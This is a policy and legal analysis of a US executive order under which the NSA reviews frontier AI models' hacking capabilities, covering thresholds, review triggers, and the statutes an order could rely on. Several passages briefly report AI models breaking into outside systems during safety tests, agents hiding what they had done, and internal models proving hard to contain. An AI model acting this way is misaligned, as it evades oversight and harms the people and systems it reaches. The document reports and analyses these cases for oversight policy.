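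Ten attempts can be too few to tell whether a model is above a threshold. Mythos Preview took over the institute's network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. If the NSA had set its threshold at success in half of all attempts, these results would not show whether either version was above it. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first version and about 26% to 88% for the later one, and both ranges include 50%. Testers would need roughly 100 attempts to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points.

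An attacker may also need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. Early failures might raise an alarm on a defended network, but someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can fail any number of times without anyone noticing. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20 each. A model with a 0.1% chance of finding a serious flaw in each run would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in a thousand runs. A useful threshold would therefore be based on what a model can achieve within a specified budget.

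Tests also go out of date. Models went from being unable to do the institute's expert-level tasks to solving most of them in about a year. At the rate the institute estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. A fixed threshold that covers only one exceptional model in spring could cover every new frontier model by the following winter.

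Whether the NSA should then raise the threshold depends on what the review is for. A model that can disable a power grid is dangerous even if ten others can do the same. But Executive Order 14409 is meant to give defenders a head start, and they gain little from early access to a model that is no better than one attackers can already download. For that purpose, the threshold should rise as the best open-weight models improve. Officials would then be relaxing the rule even as attacks became easier, so they would need another policy, such as paying for repairs, for dangers that are already widespread.

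### What to keep secret

The NSA has good reasons to keep its test tasks secret. If they became public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model might score well by remembering the answers. Some tasks may also contain unpatched software flaws or reveal how the NSA attacks foreign networks.

But a developer needs to know whether a model is likely to be covered, preferably before it plans a launch. California's law requires state officials, when they recommend changes to its definitions each year from 2027, to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold does fairly well on these criteria, while a classified capability threshold does badly on all three.

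Law firms could give clients only limited help. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advised developers to assess whether their current or planned models might be covered. Pillsbury gave similar advice and suggested that boards ask whether any of their companies' systems were close to frontier capabilities. A cautious company might submit every model, which would add to the NSA's workload, while a less cautious one could decide that none of its models qualified.

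*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the NSA to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The agency could give developers a rough guide to the threshold without publishing its tasks, for instance by announcing whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are over it. Developers could then compare a new model with those two on public tests. This would be imprecise, because public and classified tests may rank models differently, but it would reveal very little to an attacker. The NSA could also publish old tasks once software makers had fixed the software flaws used in those tasks.

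Developers already set their own capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess such thresholds. The public can therefore learn more about the companies' thresholds than about the government's.

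Secrecy about the threshold does more harm as the consequences of being covered grow. Under the order, a developer that guesses wrong about whether its model is covered has broken no rule. If agencies made review a condition of federal contracts, or Congress made it compulsory, developers would need a clearer description of the threshold and a way to challenge a result.

### Company size and individual designation

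Revenue is much easier to measure than hacking ability, and a company can't reduce it with a clever training method. A rule based on company size could also cover everything the company builds, including models it never sells. California uses revenue only as a second test. Any company that trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish basic information and report serious incidents. It must also publish a safety framework and report on internal risks if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

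A revenue test can miss dangerous models because they don't always come from companies with large sales. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything. Because of the one-year delay, a company that passed $500 million in February 2026 also would not count as large until January 2027. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to act again.

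The state's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used training cost instead, covering models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. A cost threshold would cover the well-funded start-up with no sales. But as computing gets cheaper, equally capable models will cost less to train, so more of them would fall below a fixed dollar limit. Thomas notes that Anthropic has proposed combining several financial measures.

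Officials can also designate models or companies one at a time. The EU uses this as a backup. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it based on factors such as its size, training data and computing. The Commission could in principle designate the smaller model from the table even though it is below 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

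Designation deals best with cases that nobody foresaw, but it gives officials the most room for favouritism. It can also be slow and end up in court, as the government found when it designated MetLife. The EU's guidelines set out a procedure for contesting a decision, and an American order would need a similar procedure if designation carried real duties. Otherwise a company under pressure, as Anthropic was in June, would have to negotiate with the same officials who had singled it out.

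### What should start the review

Officials must also decide when to review the models they select. The earlier a review starts, the more harm it can prevent, but the less there is to test. The table compares how six possible triggers would apply to the two kinds of model that cause the most difficulty.

| Trigger | Model kept inside the company | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes a threshold | Covered before anyone uses it | Covered before publication |
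| Internal use begins | Covered | Covered before publication |
| Trusted partners get access | Missed | Missed if the developer goes straight to publication |
| Public release | Missed | Too late, unless the developer must give notice |
| Jailbreak | Rarely relevant | Of little use, because users can remove the safeguards |
| Incident | Covered if someone notices | Covered, but nobody can recall the copies |

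A trigger based on a threshold crossed during training gives officials the most warning. Under the EU law, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model qualifies, and California counts a company as a frontier developer even if it has only begun a sufficiently large training run. But a half-trained model may not yet show the abilities that worry officials, and later reinforcement learning can change its abilities. This trigger is therefore better suited to a short notice, with details such as a planned completion date and a proposed test schedule, than to a full review.

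Executive Order 14409 uses sharing with partners as its trigger, which makes sense for an order meant to help defenders, because partners are the first outsiders who could leak or misuse a model. Public release is the easiest event to define and see. California's trigger falls between the two. A developer must publish its report before or when it makes a new model available to third parties, unless those parties mainly want it for development or evaluation. Project Glasswing's partners wanted Mythos for security work, so giving them access would probably trigger the requirement.

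Developers update their models often, so a release rule also has to define what counts as a new model. California requires another report for a "substantially modified" version and lets large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what is substantial. That avoids a new report for every minor fix, but it leaves an important decision to the company. For hacking capabilities, a better rule would be to repeat a short test after each update and require a full review only if the score had risen by more than a set amount or the developer had weakened the safeguards.

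### Jailbreaks and incidents

With the June directive, the government acted on a jailbreak without a rule for how serious one must be to trigger action. People find minor jailbreaks in almost every model, and if each one led to a review, reviewers would have little time for anything else.

Officials could measure a jailbreak with the same test they use for the model. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and Heron scores 70% without its safeguards and 5% with them. A jailbreak that raises the public version's score to 12% exposes a flaw in the safeguards but leaves most of Heron's dangerous ability out of reach, so it should trigger an ordinary repair. One that raises the score to 60% in effect releases a covered model to everyone and should trigger an urgent review. Officials should also check whether older models can already do what the jailbreak unlocked, as Anthropic said in June that they could.

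An incident is the strongest evidence of danger, but it arrives later than other evidence. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can also count if it undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

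Most of the break-ins that companies disclosed in July would probably not meet this definition, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was small. OpenAI's agents that tried to hide what they had done come closest. An incident trigger for hacking should have a much lower threshold, such as any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system. Even then, it would work only if someone detected the break-in, and both OpenAI and Anthropic at first missed break-ins by their own models.

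### Models that stay inside the company

Internal models have become a bigger problem for rules triggered by release since the summer. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a review triggered by release would miss the most capable models in the country.

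Keeping a model internal reduces the danger from criminals, who would have to steal it, but does nothing to stop the model itself from breaking out. Anthropic told Axios that being internal does not make a model safe. Employees may use it with fewer safeguards than the public would get, so waiting for a jailbreak before reviewing the model would be pointless.

California's law goes further than the federal order here. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries give officials some idea of what the companies have, but models can improve a lot in three months, and the summaries don't let officials test them.

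A trigger based on internal use also needs a careful definition. The break-ins disclosed in July happened during safety tests, so a rule that applied only from "deployment within the company" might have started too late. A better rule would require a check before a model first runs as an agent with tools that could reach the internet, whether for work or for a test. The check could be a short review of how the developer has isolated the model, since nobody would yet know its full abilities.

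### Open-weight models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a difficult case for almost every method. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%. A threshold of 85% would have excluded the filtered model, while a threshold of 50% would have covered K3.1 Pro with or without the filtering.

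The lower score might not last, because anyone who has the weights can train the model on the missing material. Testers should therefore try this before deciding that an open-weight model is under the threshold. They should also remove its safeguards, since any user could do the same.

Timing is just as difficult. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Even if it had given the US government access on the first day, a 30-day review would have had 18 days left when the weights became public. For open-weight models, the useful trigger is the decision to publish the weights, reported early enough for defenders to prepare. An American order could realistically get that notice only from domestic developers.

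Later changes to a model raise the question of who is responsible. Freshfields explains that in the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training computing, or 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the larger model in the earlier example. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that. The European rule makes sense for deciding who must write the documentation, but it wouldn't cover many of the changes that matter most for hacking.

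US agencies can still download a foreign open-weight model, test it and warn software makers about the flaws it finds. They can also use its score to decide how far ahead an American model must be before early access is worthwhile. Neither step needs Moonshot's cooperation, but attackers will already have the model by the time agencies start.

### The "Super Intelligence" definition

Executive Order 14434, the renaming order of 29 September, did not change which models the government reviews. The new name applies to federal agencies' letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order kept the existing statutory definition of AI and did not change earlier regulations, contracts or presidential actions, which would include the June order's classified threshold.

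That definition is too broad to identify frontier models. It covers any machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, so it includes spam filters as well as Mythos.

The order also gave science adviser Michael Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. No draft was publicly known a week after the 28 November deadline. If Kratsios simply renames the existing category, the draft will make no difference to frontier review. A narrower definition could matter more, because any program whose legal basis refers to AI might then cover fewer systems, but only Congress can change the statute.

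## What an order can require without Congress

An executive order can define a frontier model in any way the president likes, but developers have to obey the order only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power to bind them. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by asking developers to cooperate. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) noted that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

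### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running through a strike. The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him that power. The Defense Production Act did contain a procedure for taking property, but Truman's lawyers thought it too cumbersome for the emergency.

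Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case, which sorted presidential actions by what Congress has done.

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances.
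- **Congress has opposed the action, openly or by implication.** The president wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and leaves Congress no say.

Jackson treated the steel seizure as one Congress had opposed, because lawmakers had written other procedures for such disputes and had rejected a general seizure power in 1947.

Suppose a president ordered developers to keep every covered frontier model off the market until the NSA approved it. No statute authorises that, but Congress has not rejected the idea either, so the government would argue that Congress had been silent. The companies would answer that Truman lost the steel seizure case during the Korean War, and that members of Congress are now writing bills to create this power because it does not exist. The companies would probably win. An order therefore has to rely on existing laws, and the rest of the dispute is about how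 much those laws allow.

### Directions to agencies

A president's legal authority is strongest when he tells agencies how to use powers and money they already have. Most of Executive Order 14409 does this.

Such directions become vulnerable to legal challenge when the president aims them at one company. On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued, citing the steel case to argue that he had no authority to give that direction. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

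But she also held that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully by carrying out the instruction, because its purpose was to punish Anthropic for protected speech. The agencies had described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping". An order to stop buying from any developer that refused a security review would be easier to defend if it applied to every company and gave each one notice and a chance to respond.

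### Conditions on federal purchasing

The government can generally choose its own suppliers. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 also lets the president set purchasing policies he considers necessary for an economical and efficient system. The law has no expiry date.

Courts disagree about how much the Procurement Act allows. Jimmy Carter used it to make contractors follow his wage and price guidelines, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his order in 1979. When Joe Biden used it in 2021 to require Covid-19 vaccination for contractors' staff, three appeals courts ruled against him, largely because they thought a public-health rule had too little to do with purchasing. In 2024 two more appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about his minimum wage for contractors.

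A president could order agencies to buy an AI model only after CAISI has examined it. The Pentagon already uses contracts to set conditions on AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". Arnold & Porter expected that standards from the voluntary framework might reappear in procurement in this way.

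An agency could easily defend a testing condition on a model it was buying, because any buyer has an interest in whether a product is safe. A testing condition on a model that the developer kept for its own staff would be much harder to defend, because the government would be using its purchase to regulate a model it wasn't buying.

The bigger weakness is that a developer can give up the sale. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company had far more to lose from private contractors. It estimated that its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars if the government's measures, including a ban on dealings with Pentagon contractors, came back into force. A condition covering contractors' own use of AI would therefore put much more pressure on developers, but the government would have to connect that use to the work it was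 paying for. In Anthropic's case, the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration direct industry during the Korean War. Recent presidents have used it much more widely, for the Covid-19 pandemic, clean energy and mineral production, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2026 the administration said it would use the act to raise fuel output, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026) objects in the Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. This history would help a president who wanted to apply the act to AI, although a sceptical judge might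 see it as a reason to limit the act's use.

The act is still in force, but most of it is about to expire. The defence authorisation law of December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September then extended it to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House bill would extend it for five years. A few sections have no expiry date, including one on voluntary agreements between companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

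The act's best-known power is in Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says this power lets the president make companies accept and prioritize federal contracts. On 24 February Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to make the company supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday.

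Title I would be a poor basis for early access to new models. The Commerce Department's rules let a company turn down a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were regular terms. Any developer could argue that it does not supply a model it has not yet released.

Title I is even less suited to delaying public release. Before the president can use it to control the general civilian distribution of a material, he has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. A model is hard to describe as scarce because its developer can copy it at almost no cost, though the chips that run it may be scarce.

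### The reporting duty in Biden's order

Section 705 of the act is more useful for AI oversight. It allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony, as needed to administer the act. A person who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security has long used this power to send companies compulsory surveys about defence supply chains.

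Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, applied Section 705 to AI. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups.

- **Developers of very large models** had to describe what they were training or planned to train, who held the weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.
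- **Owners of very large computing clusters** had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The line was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

The cluster and model thresholds covered different companies. A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would need about 29 days to reach the order's model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example had a maximum speed of 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, half the cluster threshold. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but 69 days of training on it would have produced a model above the model threshold.

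The Commerce Department sent its first requests in early 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and it expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

No developer challenged the duty in court, so its legality is still uncertain. Critics said that Congress wrote Section 705 to find out what industry could produce, and that a model's answers to questions about weapons had nothing to do with production. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A court would probably accept this more readily for reports about hacking ability and stolen weights than for reports about topics such as bias.

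A bolder president might also try to base government testing on Section 705 by arguing that a model is "property" and that running it through the NSA's tests is an inspection. The text could be read that way, but the section is about gathering information, and a judge might think Congress meant business premises.

Incident reports would fit Section 705 better. After the summer's break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting with power to investigate, according to the institute's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*. An order could require such reports from American developers if Congress renewed the act. If Congress let the act lapse, Section 705 would by its own terms last another two years, but officials would find it hard to explain why they needed the information.

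### Agreements between rivals

Thomas would base an early self-regulatory organization on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, including competitors, when conditions may threaten national defence. Companies that act within the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An agreement can last up to five years before it needs renewal.

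In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment. The Maritime Administration uses it to arrange commercial ships for the military.

In the earlier example, each of the two AI developers gained by launching while the other waited. They could agree that both would wait 60 days, use the same tests and warn each other about jailbreaks.

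Nobody could make a company join, and a lab that stayed out could launch while the others waited out their 60 days. The legal risk comes mainly from outsiders, such as customers or smaller rivals. If one sued, the companies would have to prove that their joint delay was part of the approved agreement. A specific agreement, with a list of tests and a maximum delay, would protect them better than a general promise to cooperate on safety.

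### The supply-chain label on Anthropic

Two statutes allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Both grew out of fears that foreign enemies would tamper with government computers. In March 2026, the Pentagon applied the label to an American company, Anthropic, for the first time, according to Quartz (2026).

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible. Both limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems.

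On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses. Chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. On Friday afternoon Trump announced his government-wide ban, and about an hour later Hegseth ordered the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Two formal letters followed, one under each statute. The statutes send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, as Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes.

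| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" it |
| Effect | Keeps the supplier out of purchases for national security systems | Can keep the supplier out of a wider range of federal technology purchases |
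| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won on 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. Hegseth's case rested on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had ordered the label. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the government later accepted that the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The remaining justification was a lack of trust, which Michael partly blamed on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin found this to be retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, and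 that arguing openly about contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur.

The Pentagon's other conduct made its fears hard to believe. Days before, it had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed a label meant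 for saboteurs.

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the other label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld that label, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found no violation of the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

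The result depended mostly on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains that the majority read the verb as skilful control, which requires no bad intent. The majority therefore considered what Anthropic did, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that the majority had turned an ordinary contract dispute into a security risk.

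Henderson's reading of the whole phrase is better, because "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "an adversary" in the older one, so it may have meant this one to apply more broadly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, only one of the two labels remains in force. The older statute has no expiry date, and the newer one lasts until the end of 2033.

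If the September ruling survives, officials could use the label to punish developers that resist review. Suppose a developer offered the NSA access to Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier examples, but refused to let the agency use it to attack foreign networks. If the government was also buying Heron, officials could treat that restriction as a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading. They could then exclude the company from federal technology contracts, but they could not stop it from selling Heron to everyone else.

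### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the law behind most financial sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he can investigate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The act is permanent, but each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, the harshest penalty of any available tool.

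Presidents have already applied the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to AI computing. In January 2021, Trump used it to order rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's 2023 order called for the rules to also make these companies report foreigners who rented computing power to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but never completed it.

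In principle, a president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop developers from serving users in China without showing that online use is an export. But the act exempts "informational materials" and personal communications. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly because of those exemptions. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too, although that argument is weaker when the answer is a working exploit.

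The act also provides little authority over releases inside the United States. When an American company sells a model to an American hospital, no foreigner is directly involved. Officials could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, but by that logic the president could regulate almost any large company in an emergency.

### Clear authority and the tariff ruling

The Supreme Court has become less willing to find sweeping powers in old statutes. Under its "major questions" doctrine, which it set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the government needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. Licensing frontier AI would very likely count as such a decision.

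Trump used the 1977 emergency-powers act to impose tariffs on most of the world. The act lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. On 20 February 2026, the Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

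The decision weakens the legal case for any order that bases a licensing system on general statutory language. A power to collect information, such as Section 705, does not naturally include a power to forbid a release. The ruling is less of a problem for a ban on serving foreign adversaries, because the 1977 act expressly allows the president to "prohibit" transactions. It should also have little effect on a reporting duty that covers perhaps a dozen companies.

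### Restraints before publication

Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which makes it especially hard for the government to stop speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

A closer comparison is *United States v. Progressive*, in which a federal judge in 1979 temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically restricts such information, and on the scale of the possible harm. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. A president who wanted to hold back a model would have no such statute to rely on, and would lose the main reason for the restraint once a foreign rival published an equally capable model.

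How far this protection covers AI depends on what the developer is doing. Selling access to a tool that breaks into networks looks more like a commercial service than a publication. Posting weights for anyone to study is closer to publishing the source code that courts protected in the encryption cases. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965, the Supreme Court has required systems that license speech to have short deadlines and quick access to a judge. An open-ended wait under a classified test would meet neither requirement. Requiring confidential reports to an agency is much safer legally, because developers would have to disclose only facts and would remain free to publish.

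### What the next president can undo

Revoking an order does not automatically undo everything agencies did under it. The Commerce Department's reporting rule was especially vulnerable when Trump revoked Biden's order because it was still a proposal. If the department had finalized the rule, officials would have had to repeal it through a separate process and give reasons that a court could review.

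Agreements can outlast the order that encouraged them. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, survived the revocation of Biden's order. An order that quickly produced signed agreements or finished regulations would therefore have more lasting effects than one that only announced a process.

The table lists four things officials might want from a developer and the authority most likely to hold up in court for each.

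| Aim | Best available authority | Who would have to comply | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Any developer above a set line | Most of the act expires on 11 December, and safety reports may be too far from its purpose |
| Testing | Conditions on federal purchasing | Developers that want federal sales, for the models they offer | A developer can give up the sales, and courts may reject conditions on its other models |
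| Delay | A voluntary agreement under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Companies that sign | A rival that stays out can launch first |
| Blocking | Export controls or emergency economic powers, for foreign users only | Developers that serve those users | Online use may not be an export, a model's answers may be exempt information, and neither law covers ordinary releases to Americans |

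## Whether voluntary review works in practice

No statute clearly lets a president make developers submit their models for testing, so Executive Order 14409 depends on their cooperation. Some critics say developers can't really refuse, which would make the review a licence in effect. Others say the review achieves little because a developer can ignore whatever officials find. Events since June provide some evidence on both points, but the administration has withheld much of the record.

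### How officials drew up the August framework

A few days before the order's 1 August deadline for designing the review, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the design was nearly final. It was still unclear how reviews would run, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the process was truly voluntary.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft of the framework and commented on it. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete and that the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official who confirmed this for CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details of its contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*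 (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework as a test of what advanced American models can do as hacking tools, which is also how the order defines the task.

White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the attendees and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But one of her sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

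Consulting the three labs made sense because they would supply most of the models. But it also let the companies facing review help write its terms. The labs' smaller competitors, and hospitals that might want early access, had no comparable chance to object.

### What people at the briefings described

Several people briefed on the meetings outlined the framework to Axios. It covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Nobody could say which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

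Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This should make the tests more accurate, because further training can change what a model can do, but it leaves less time to act on the results. A developer can add or retrain a safeguard quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable's new classifier in less than three weeks. Removing a dangerous ability from the model itself could take much longer than the 30 days. Late submission also doesn't cover the months when a company's own staff use a model before its release.

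One reported term could partly fill that gap, depending on whose employees it covers. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited" from accessing it. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees. If she is right, the framework restricts internal use for a month, which the order itself doesn't do. The term could also mean government employees, which fits the order better because the order asks for protection against insider risk when officials receive a model. In that case, the term would protect the developer's secrets without restricting internal use.

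The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably not have volunteered anyway, so the exclusion matters most for American companies. Some of Nolan's sources thought the exclusion would help developers trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

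This exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so defenders need a warning more before an open release than before a closed one. Officials could have offered open-weight developers the same voluntary early access without restricting publication.

### The dispute over publishing it

The order classifies the NSA's tests and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them. That is not a security reason for withholding the framework. The NSA's test tasks could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how the framework's rules on confidentiality, access logs and the choice of partners would help one.

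In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the effort. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Even a developer willing to submit a model can't easily prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen.

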